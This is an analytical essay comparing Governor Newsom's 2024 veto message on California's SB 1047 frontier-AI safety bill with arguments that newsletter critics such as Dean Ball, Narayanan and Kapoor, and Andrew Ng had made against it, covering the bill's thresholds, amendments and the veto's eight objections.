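# Which Critics' Arguments Governor Newsom's 2024 SB 1047 Veto Message Adopted

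## The bill, the veto and the critics

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it to the legislature with a signed letter of reasons, called a veto message. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, could give the public a false sense of security, and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI is heading.

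Critics had been making similar objections for months, many of them in newsletters that people in AI and AI policy read. The veto gave these critics the outcome they wanted, but it is less clear whether Newsom also endorsed their reasoning. A governor can veto a bill for his own reasons, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that he agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a catastrophe. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers.

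The bill passed both houses comfortably. According to FastDemocracy's log of its progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Wiener introduced it on 7 February, the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it returned to the Senate, which concurred 30–9 on 29 August. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine, although Wiener had conceded a good deal to opponents between the two votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Assembly's 48 votes were short of that, and the bill died.

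### What the final bill required

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the California Legislature sent it to Newsom, put most of its duties on the developers of "covered models", meaning models large and expensive enough to fall under the bill. The duties began before training, in which a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters by running it on large amounts of data. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions for ordering a shutdown. The bill required it to publish this protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and to show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

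Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the audit. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

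The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Discrimination in hiring, deepfakes and privacy breaches, which several other AI bills addressed that year, were outside the definition unless they reached that scale.

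The shutdown duty applied only to training runs and to copies under the developer's control, a narrower scope than some opponents supposed. A company that released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, did not have to switch off the copies on other people's machines.

The bill also imposed duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to establish who the customer was, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines in use. The bill protected employees of covered developers who reported violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They could also report dangerous models too small to be covered, under one of the few provisions that applied to models below the bill's size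 threshold.

The Attorney General could sue for penalties and damages, and an employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, was the bill's leading defender among the newsletter writers. He argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency, because a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster would already face lawsuits and probably lose them.

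The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, from the open-source community, the AI industry, and the fields of weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The Board's main power would have been to approve or reject the regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, wrote under the bill. None of these could have taken effect without the Board's approval.

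### Which models it covered

The rule for which models the bill covered changed more than any other part of the bill, and it matters most to the comparison with Newsom's message. The bill measured a model's size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if people could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for leading models. It also covered models that fell short on one particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

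The performance clause mattered because training methods improve. A model trained in 2027 might match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations while using a fraction of the computation, and the February text would still have covered it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the March version, still listed both ways of qualifying as a covered model, and the Senate passed the bill in May with a version of the clause in it.

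On 5 June 2024, Wiener removed a clause that critics had feared would come to cover smaller models over time, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that week. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* as amended that day, a covered model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs at market prices. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* gives his explanation in its headline. In September, Newsom faulted the bill for covering only the largest models, a limit that resulted partly from Wiener's June concession to critics.

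In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz complained that the concession would cause the law to weaken over time, when it had previously grown stronger, because each year $100 million buys more computation and the same amount of computation yields a more capable model.

Two later rounds of amendment completed the definition. Under the 5 June text, a model made by fine-tuning, or training an existing model on further data, stopped counting as a derivative of the original once the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The Assembly's privacy committee replaced that share with a fixed count of 3 × 10^25 operations and let the state update the compute figures. In August Wiener added a cost floor, so that anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became responsible for the result. Below either threshold,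 the original developer remained responsible. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented the cost floor as protection for open-source developers.

| Version | Line for a newly trained model | Line for fine-tuning | Could the state change the lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance | None | No |
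| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original training compute | No |
| 20 June 2024 | Same as 5 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Operation counts from 2027, dollar figure never |
| Final text, August 2024 | Same as 5 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Operation counts from 2027, dollar figures never |

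The bill's provision for updating its computing thresholds bears directly on Newsom's complaint that regulation has to keep pace with the technology. The final text required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating both thresholds to reflect technological developments and cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency had to consider how much computing power had gone into the models found likely to cause such harm, the thresholds used in federal rules, and input from academics, industry and the open-source community. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

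The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis that proposed this power, gave reasons for either lowering or raising the threshold. The most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, and a model of that size might one day be dangerous. The European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25. On the other hand, models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and testing them would waste time. The committee also doubted the fine-tuning figure. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable specification, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but the company reported that its models began to change their behavior after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, by the committee's calculation.

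In practice, the agency could use its power mostly to exempt models, not to cover more of them. A model had to exceed a set number of operations, T, and also cost more than $100 million. If p is the market price of one operation, the effective threshold was the larger of T and $100 million divided by p. The agency controlled only T. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering T to the European figure would have covered no additional models. Raising T to 10^27 would have exempted many. Mowshowitz likewise concluded in his guide that the state could raise the thresholds but not, in effect, lower them.

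The committee partly acknowledged this. It noted that the agency could not change the $100 million figure, and that the Legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations became cheap and models of that size proved dangerous. But the agency already could not have covered the committee's own example, a dangerous model at 10^25 operations, because it would have cost about $7 million at Clark's price. The bill included a way to adapt, but only the Legislature could have extended it to models that were both cheap and dangerous.

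### The newsletter writers and the scale of agreement

Mowshowitz defended the bill because he favored model-level regulation, which binds a model's developer regardless of how people later use the model. The alternative is use-based regulation, which binds those who use AI for particular purposes such as hiring or medicine. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he argued that nobody could enforce limits on use once a dangerous system existed.

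Most of the newsletter critics took the opposite view. Dean Ball, in 2024 a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, began attacking the bill in *Hyperdimensional* the month Wiener introduced it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Snake Oil* that a model's safety depends on the setting in which people use it. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, urged lawmakers in his letters in *The Batch* to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote about the bill and open-weight models in *Interconnects*.

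A critique from February concerns a different version of the bill from the one Newsom vetoed. The early text included the performance clause, a penalty of perjury for false certifications and a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. All three were gone by the end of August, so an objection to any of them could be right about the early bill but irrelevant to the veto.

Every comparison between a critic's argument and the veto message uses the same five grades. Newsom's remark that smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as large ones can illustrate them:

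- Same wording: the critic made the point in the same distinctive words and drew the same conclusion from it.
- Same premise: the critic gave the same reason for the same conclusion in other words, for instance that a cheap model can do as much harm as an expensive one, so a size line protects the public badly.
- Same conclusion only: the critic also rejected the size line, but for another reason, such as the burden on open-weight developers.
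- Absent: the argument has no counterpart in the message. An objection that the bill violated free speech would be one.
- Opposed: Newsom rejected the argument. He did this to people who say "there's no problem here to solve".

Only the top two grades count as adoption, because the veto message must share both the critic's premise and the critic's conclusion. Agreeing that Newsom should veto the bill is not enough, and neither is sharing a premise but drawing a different conclusion from it. Mowshowitz, for example, also worried about capable models below the bill's threshold, but he wanted a stronger bill.

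The grades measure resemblance between texts, which is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem. Newsom named no critic in his message, and by September the main objections had been circulating for months in newsletters, letters and hearings, so he or his staff could have found the same point in many places or reached it on their own. Even identical wording may come from a common source. An argument that persuaded Newsom in private could also be missing from a letter he wrote for the public.

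## What the veto message says, claim by claim

Newsom's letter to the state senators is about 750 words. It opens with a neutral description of the bill, followed by praise for California's AI industry and for other AI bills that legislators had sent him that year. Four paragraphs in the middle contain most of the case against SB 1047, which they present in eight claims.

### The objections

Newsom began with what he described as the central question, whether to regulate models based on the cost and computation needed to build them or on their actual risks regardless of either. He never answered explicitly, but in his later objections he assumed that actual risk is the right criterion (claim 1). He did not mention that the final bill used both. Cost and computation determined which developers had to comply, but whether a developer could release its model depended on the risk of critical harm.

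Newsom then argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" about controlling AI (claim 2). He gave no evidence for this prediction about what people would believe. It also depends on his next claim, that smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones or more so (claim 3). If smaller models never became that dangerous, the public would have little reason to worry about the models the bill left out. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model and did not specify what kind of danger he meant.

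The same sentence ends with a warning that innovation that benefits the public might suffer (claim 4). Grammatically, the small models would cause the harm, but Newsom presumably meant that the bill would. He returned to the theme only briefly, in his closing paragraph. Yet R Street, a free-market think tank that opposed the bill, presented the warning as his reason for the veto. Its article the next day quoted the part of the sentence about innovation but not the part about smaller models.

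Newsom next wrote that the bill took no account of whether an AI system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data (claim 5). That is largely accurate, since a developer's main duties did not depend on the setting where customers would use the model.

He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system (claim 6). This claim is harder to match to the bill's text. Mowshowitz replied that the bill addressed only whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict its functions. A company that used someone else's covered model to answer customer emails would have had no duties under the bill unless it had also fine-tuned the model on a very large scale. Newsom's point holds better for developers, who would have had to meet the full standard even if they meant to sell only harmless services.

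His last two objections concern time and evidence. He wrote that regulation must be adaptable and "keep pace with the technology itself" (claim 7). He did not mention that the bill provided for yearly updates to its compute thresholds and would have required developers to review their safety protocols annually for changes in a model's capabilities and in industry practice. He also did not mention the $100 million cost floor, a better example of rigidity because it could change only with inflation.

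Newsom's final complaint was that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities (claim 8). He did not define the phrase. The best guide to its meaning is a press release from the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), in which his office announced that he had asked experts to develop such an analysis of frontier models' capabilities and the accompanying risks. He had therefore faulted the bill for lacking a kind of study that he was only then commissioning. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help lead the work. The group released its final report in June 2025, and the Office of the Governor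 of California (2025) described it as resting on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what the technology can do.

The complaint has some basis in the bill's text. The legislative findings at the start are four short paragraphs that cite no data, including one warning that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, Wiener answered that leading AI experts had helped craft the bill and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". But experts can help draft a bill without publishing an analysis of where the technology is heading.

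However, the bill already relied on the work Newsom praised as evidence-based, the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing, which weakens his complaint. Developers had to consider that guidance, and the state's audit rules and safety guidance had to be consistent with it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes his demand for evidence alongside similar calls from others, and argues that delaying transparency rules on such grounds is counterproductive. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence through published safety protocols and audit reports.

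### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. Like Wiener, he saw a need to act before a catastrophe. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that the state should put proactive guardrails in place, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not say whether "bad actors" meant careless developers, malicious users or both.

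He also rejected opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI risks that might affect national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence.

Ball welcomed the veto but warned readers that Newsom intended to regulate AI further, quoting these passages at length the next day in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. Mowshowitz found them hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have required safety protocols. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, observed that Newsom did not deny in the message that the bill was a serious attempt at mandatory governance of the most powerful upcoming systems.

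Newsom also made concessions on catastrophic risk, the bill's central subject. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass casualty events. His objections to SB 1047 concerned its criteria for which developers to regulate and the evidence it was based on.

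### What Newsom left out

Newsom mentioned the companies that supply computing power and the Board of Frontier Models only in his opening description of the bill. He did not argue that the customer checks were intrusive, or that the Board was unnecessary or badly designed. He said nothing about the shutdown duty, the audits, the whistleblower protections or CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

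Newsom made no argument about liability either, although the Attorney General's power to sue was central to how the bill would have worked. Ball wrote that liability was really the only major provision to receive significant public debate, and that the customer checks had barely come up. It is therefore unsurprising that Newsom didn't mention the checks, but notable that he left out liability, which opponents had discussed most.

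The veto message also does not mention open-weight models or the open-source community, though Newsom had raised the latter in public remarks shortly before the veto. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reported in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that fear of losing large open-weight models was a major motive for the technologists who organized against the bill.

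Newsom's message uses only part of the opponents' case as Kohler and Klaus summarize it. Opponents had called the fears behind the bill alarmist and said it encroached on federal responsibility for national security. Newsom rejected both arguments. They had also warned that the bill would hurt American and Californian competitiveness, which resembles his remark about innovation. They had complained that it did nothing about nearer-term problems such as disinformation and job losses. Newsom praised other bills for addressing such problems but did not fault SB 1047 for leaving them out. He did not use the arguments that the bill would devastate open development, impede work on AI safety, or lead to overlapping state rules.

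### Whether the objections fit together

Early readers disagreed about what Newsom had objected to. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) attributes the veto to over-breadth in its headline, but to the bill being "insufficiently broad" in its first sentence. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and an opponent of the bill, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to succeed. Several people whom Mowshowitz quoted pointed out that Newsom had just criticized the bill for not covering smaller models.

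In Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' podcast discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the message "extremely puzzling." He argued that Newsom seemed to care a great deal about innovation, yet faulted the bill for not going far enough. The obvious remedy, regulating smaller models as well, would burden innovation more.

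Mowshowitz made the same argument more harshly. He was certain that Newsom would not have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower size threshold, or with none, and concluded that Newsom had not given his real reasons. Wiener likewise complained that Newsom accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. Some opponents of the bill were unconvinced too. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* accepted the point about adaptability but doubted that the neglect of smaller models was the bill's main problem.

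The best reply is that a bill that relies on size can be too narrow and too broad at once. Mowshowitz quoted the journalists Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, who wrote that a small model may make critical decisions about an electrical grid or handle medical records, while a large one answers customer service questions. SB 1047 would have missed the small model and covered the large one. Lowering the threshold enough to include the grid model would also bring in many harmless models, and raising it to spare the customer service model would exempt more dangerous ones. If Newsom objected to using size at all, no threshold would have satisfied him, and he could consistently have vetoed a stricter version of the bill.

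Lee's case against the bill supports this reading. He compared AI models to the computer chips of 1984. A legislator who feared remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras might have required chip makers to certify that their chips were safe, but the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera, so the danger depends on the finished device. For the same reason, Lee wanted lawmakers to regulate complete AI systems, and he called the question of what to regulate "orthogonal" to how strict the rules should be. In his view, SB 1047 was in some ways a light-touch bill that regulated the wrong thing. Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter critical of the bill, also read Newsom as worried about regulating general capabilities rather than uses, not about acting too early.

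Ball agreed on the podcast that the message contained "a lot of contradictions", but he defended Newsom's doubts about the threshold. Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI had released its o1 models, which appeared to fall below the bill's threshold but did well on benchmarks by using more computation on each answer.

This reading removes the direct contradiction, but it only partly fits Newsom's wording. He described smaller models themselves as dangerous, whereas Lee argued that danger depends on the system around a model. Newsom also did not object in general to placing duties on developers. He had just signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data and has no size threshold.

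His alternative criteria also fit the bill's subject poorly. High-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data help identify where AI might mistreat a patient or a job applicant. They are much less useful for identifying a general-purpose chatbot that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, because that person would be using it in an ordinary setting for what looks like a basic function. Newsom agreed that California must act before a catastrophe, but he did not explain how rules about use would prevent one.

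It is also unclear why incomplete coverage called for a veto. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener to widen the bill, or signed it and extended it later. Wiener wrote that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to make changes. In the same month, Newsom signed narrow AI laws without worrying that they might mislead the public. One of them, AB 2355, requires political committees, but no one else, to label AI-generated advertisements, so if partial coverage creates false confidence, that law would too.

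The worry about innovation also applies to rules that follow risk regardless of size, since they would reach small companies that SB 1047 exempted. Lee acknowledged that regulating systems could easily be stricter than regulating models. Ball feared this, citing a requirement under one of Newsom's executive orders that prospective state contractors document their uses of generative AI. The message therefore makes a coherent objection to choosing models by size, but it does not show why that objection outweighed the need for safety rules, a need Newsom accepted.

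The table sets out what a critic had to argue to share both the premise and the conclusion of each of Newsom's claims.

| Claim | What Newsom argued | What a critic had to argue to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulation should follow a system's actual risks, not its cost or computation | Cost and computation are the wrong basis for deciding what to regulate, because they do not measure risk |
| 2 | Covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security | The bill would lead people to think AI was under control when it was not |
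| 3 | Smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous or more so | Models below the threshold could do comparable harm, so the threshold protects the public badly |
| 4 | The bill might curtail innovation that benefits the public | The bill's burdens would slow useful work on AI |
| 5 | The bill ignores high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | Danger depends on where and how people use a model, so the bill should have considered use |
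| 6 | The bill applies stringent standards to basic functions of large systems | The bill burdens harmless uses merely because the model is large |
| 7 | Rules must adapt and keep pace with the technology | The bill would go out of date as AI changed |
| 8 | Rules must rest on an empirical analysis of where AI is heading | The bill lacked evidence about AI's present or future capabilities and risks |

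## What the newsletter critics had argued before the veto

The newsletter critics had almost eight months to make their case before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball began criticizing the bill the week Wiener introduced it, but according to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), it received little attention until strong objections suddenly spread across Twitter and Substack.

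Newsom vetoed the bill the critics opposed, but his veto message shared only some of their arguments. He agreed that lawmakers should consider how people use AI, and that the bill rested on too little evidence. He left out liability and open-weight models, which took up much of the critics' writing. On small models, he argued nearly the opposite of what they had.

### Ball's objections

Ball's first post, Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), mainly attacked a duty that Wiener later dropped. Before training a covered model, developers had to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties. Ball wrote that a developer who certified this and turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony. But perjury normally requires a deliberate falsehood, and Brookings'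 *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points opponents had misdescribed.

Ball doubted that any developer could honestly rule out such a capability, and he used GPT-4 to show why. Posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, he asked it in broken English for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords, and it wrote one. A hacker would only have to add a malicious link and forge the sender's address. The email itself is not dangerous, and whether the attack succeeds depends on how well the plant has secured its systems, which the developer cannot know. The developer also had to make this judgment before training, when nobody can predict everything a model will be able to do.

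Dean Ball repeated the point in April in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail for failing to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. He also described the bill's references to models that break the law on their own or "escape" from data centers as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

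Newsom did not raise the liability objection in his message. He disagreed with the remark about science fiction, at least in substance, because he accepted that California had to act before a catastrophe.

By August, Wiener had removed the perjury penalty, and the bill required developers only to take reasonable care. Ball still opposed it. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he wrote that his main criticisms had barely changed since February: politics would distort the new regulator's work, the bill required safety standards that did not exist, and its liability rules would make it difficult or impossible to release the most advanced future open-weight models.

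Ball expected the regulator to lack expertise and to face pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatened. The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, but he thought it survived "in all but name" as the Board of Frontier Models. He also thought official safety guidance would become binding in practice. Mowshowitz replied in his guide to the bill that nobody had to follow the guidance, because courts would ask only whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Newsom did not criticize the Board in his message.

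Ball feared that the bill would amount to "strict liability", under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. He had hoped that a developer's liability would depend largely on its safety plan, as he understood Anthropic to have proposed, but in the final bill the plan was only one of several things a court would consider. Ball also objected to the annual statement that developers would have to send to the Attorney General. He thought a company that released open-weight models would effectively be admitting in writing that its models were less secure than closed ones.

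Mowshowitz answered that a developer would be liable only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. By his reading, a developer would not be liable if a hacker could have done the same damage with other tools. Mowshowitz is right about the text, since reasonable care is a negligence standard, not strict liability. But Ball was predicting how judges and juries would apply the standard to a new technology, which cannot be determined from the bill's wording.

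Ball's complaint about missing safety standards is closer to the veto message. Newsom wrote that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", which is similar to saying that nobody had settled on good ones. But Ball expected officials to fill the gap with unpredictable rules of their own, while Newsom wanted rules that could adapt and praised the federal government's work on safety guidance. Because their conclusions differed, this does not count as adoption.

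The amended bill reserved a seat on the Board for an expert on weapons of mass destruction. In August, Ball suggested that this made it obvious the job belonged to the federal government. He also warned that developers might have to show California classified results from tests they had run with federal agencies. Newsom disagreed with Ball in his veto message, rejecting the view that California should stay out of AI risks that could affect national security.

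### The demand for evidence

Ball's argument about the burden of proof is the one that most closely matches the veto message. He wrote in the August post that public policy should "react to known facts" and not to anyone's guesses about a new technology, including his own. He credited much of the software industry's success to broad liability waivers and the freedom to innovate without permission. He argued that anyone who wanted to weaken those principles, even slightly, had to show that doing so was necessary, and he did not think the bill's supporters had.

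He also conceded that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without extensive, government-mandated testing was wildly irresponsible, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to reduce the harm. On this point, his dispute with the bill's supporters was about whether AI was already that dangerous.

Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical trajectory analysis shares Ball's premise that lawmakers did not know enough about AI's capabilities and risks to justify these rules. Both men used the word "trajectory", but Ball called AI's trajectory "radically uncertain" as a reason to hold off, while Newsom wanted experts to study it so that California could regulate. The grade is therefore "same premise" rather than "same wording", and the two men agreed only on what was wrong with the bill.

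Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument about evidence further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024. They began from the political principle that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and so should not rely on a number that no one can explain. They then argued that nobody can justify a specific probability that AI will cause human extinction.

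Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of observed small impacts and a physical model for extrapolating to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong records. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 percent or more, at least 100 times as high as the estimates of the least worried quarter of the forecasters.

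A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. If this minimum is ε and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of the events. Their average scores then differ by about ε² under logarithmic scoring and about ε³ under the Brier score, which measures squared error. Over N forecasts, chance makes the average score vary by about √(0.1/N). For that variation to be much smaller than the real difference, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for logarithmic scoring or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, this means a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, so no one could ever detect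 the exaggeration from a forecaster's record.

The essay is the closest of the newsletter pieces to Newsom's complaint because it also suggests a remedy like his. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted forecasters to turn from extinction to measurable milestones, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its economic effects, which is roughly what an analysis of AI's trajectory would contain. But the essay was about AI policy in general and fits SB 1047 imperfectly, because the bill concerned disasters far smaller than extinction and did not depend on any probability. They also favored policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and a supporter of the bill could have argued that publishing safety plans was one of them.

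A reader raised another objection in the essay's comments. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that nobody could estimate the risk of extinction from AI, then wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If uncertainty rules out confident claims that AI is dangerous, the reader argued, it should also rule out confident claims that restrictions would backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a note to the essay that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

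Brian Chau made a much cruder argument in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in his newsletter, From the New World, in August 2024. He wrote that the bill served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of billionaires who feared human extinction and funded one of its sponsors. Chau and Newsom both held that the bill lacked evidence, but Newsom did not accept that the fears were baseless. Chau also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, and presented his argument as a blunter version of her point, so he was repeating an argument already circulating among politicians.

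Mowshowitz argued against waiting for more evidence. He wrote that the leading AI companies expected to build systems as capable as people within three to five years, which left only one to three generations of products, and that any response to an exponentially growing technology comes "too early, or too late". He agreed that it was too soon for detailed rules on how to build AI, but he saw this as a reason to begin with transparency. He argued that lawmakers would never have enough evidence if they waited for it without requiring companies to disclose anything. Ball wanted to postpone legislation until more was known, whereas Mowshowitz wanted a law that would help collect the missing information. Newsom commissioned research but vetoed the bill.

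### Regulating uses instead of models

The critics' argument closest to the veto message was that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument most fully in *AI safety is not a model property*, from March 2024. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, for what purpose and in what setting.

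Like Ball, they used phishing as an example. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm comes from the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. To keep a model from ever writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They made the same argument about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse to help with bioengineering in general. They argued that disinformation is no easier to prevent, because people can mislead with true statements, and cited research finding that accurate but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

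The newsletter critics concluded that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The critics also faulted policymakers for settling "rather arbitrarily" on 10^26 operations as the point where risks justify intervention. SB 1047 used the same figure, although the essay does not discuss the bill.

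Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has the same premise as Newsom's claims that regulation should follow actual risk instead of computation and that the bill ignored the setting in which people use AI. But Newsom's criteria of high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data suggest rules for hospitals, employers and banks that use AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly wanted stronger defenses for whatever attackers might target. Their argument was mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents. SB 1047 covered both misuse and harm from models acting with little human oversight.

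Ng applied the argument to the bill itself in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter to readers of *The Batch* after the Senate vote in May. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some bombs, but the public would also lose the blenders and dialysis machines. Regulators could instead judge the risk of each finished product and ban some kinds of munitions outright. Ng credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications, so his letter and their essay are not independent sources of the idea.

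Ng's letter also contains the closest match for Newsom's objection that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions. In Ng's example, a rule on motors meant to prevent bombs also burdens a basic use, the blender. Ng was mainly concerned with liability, but he shared Newsom's premise that regulating the underlying technology burdens its harmless uses.

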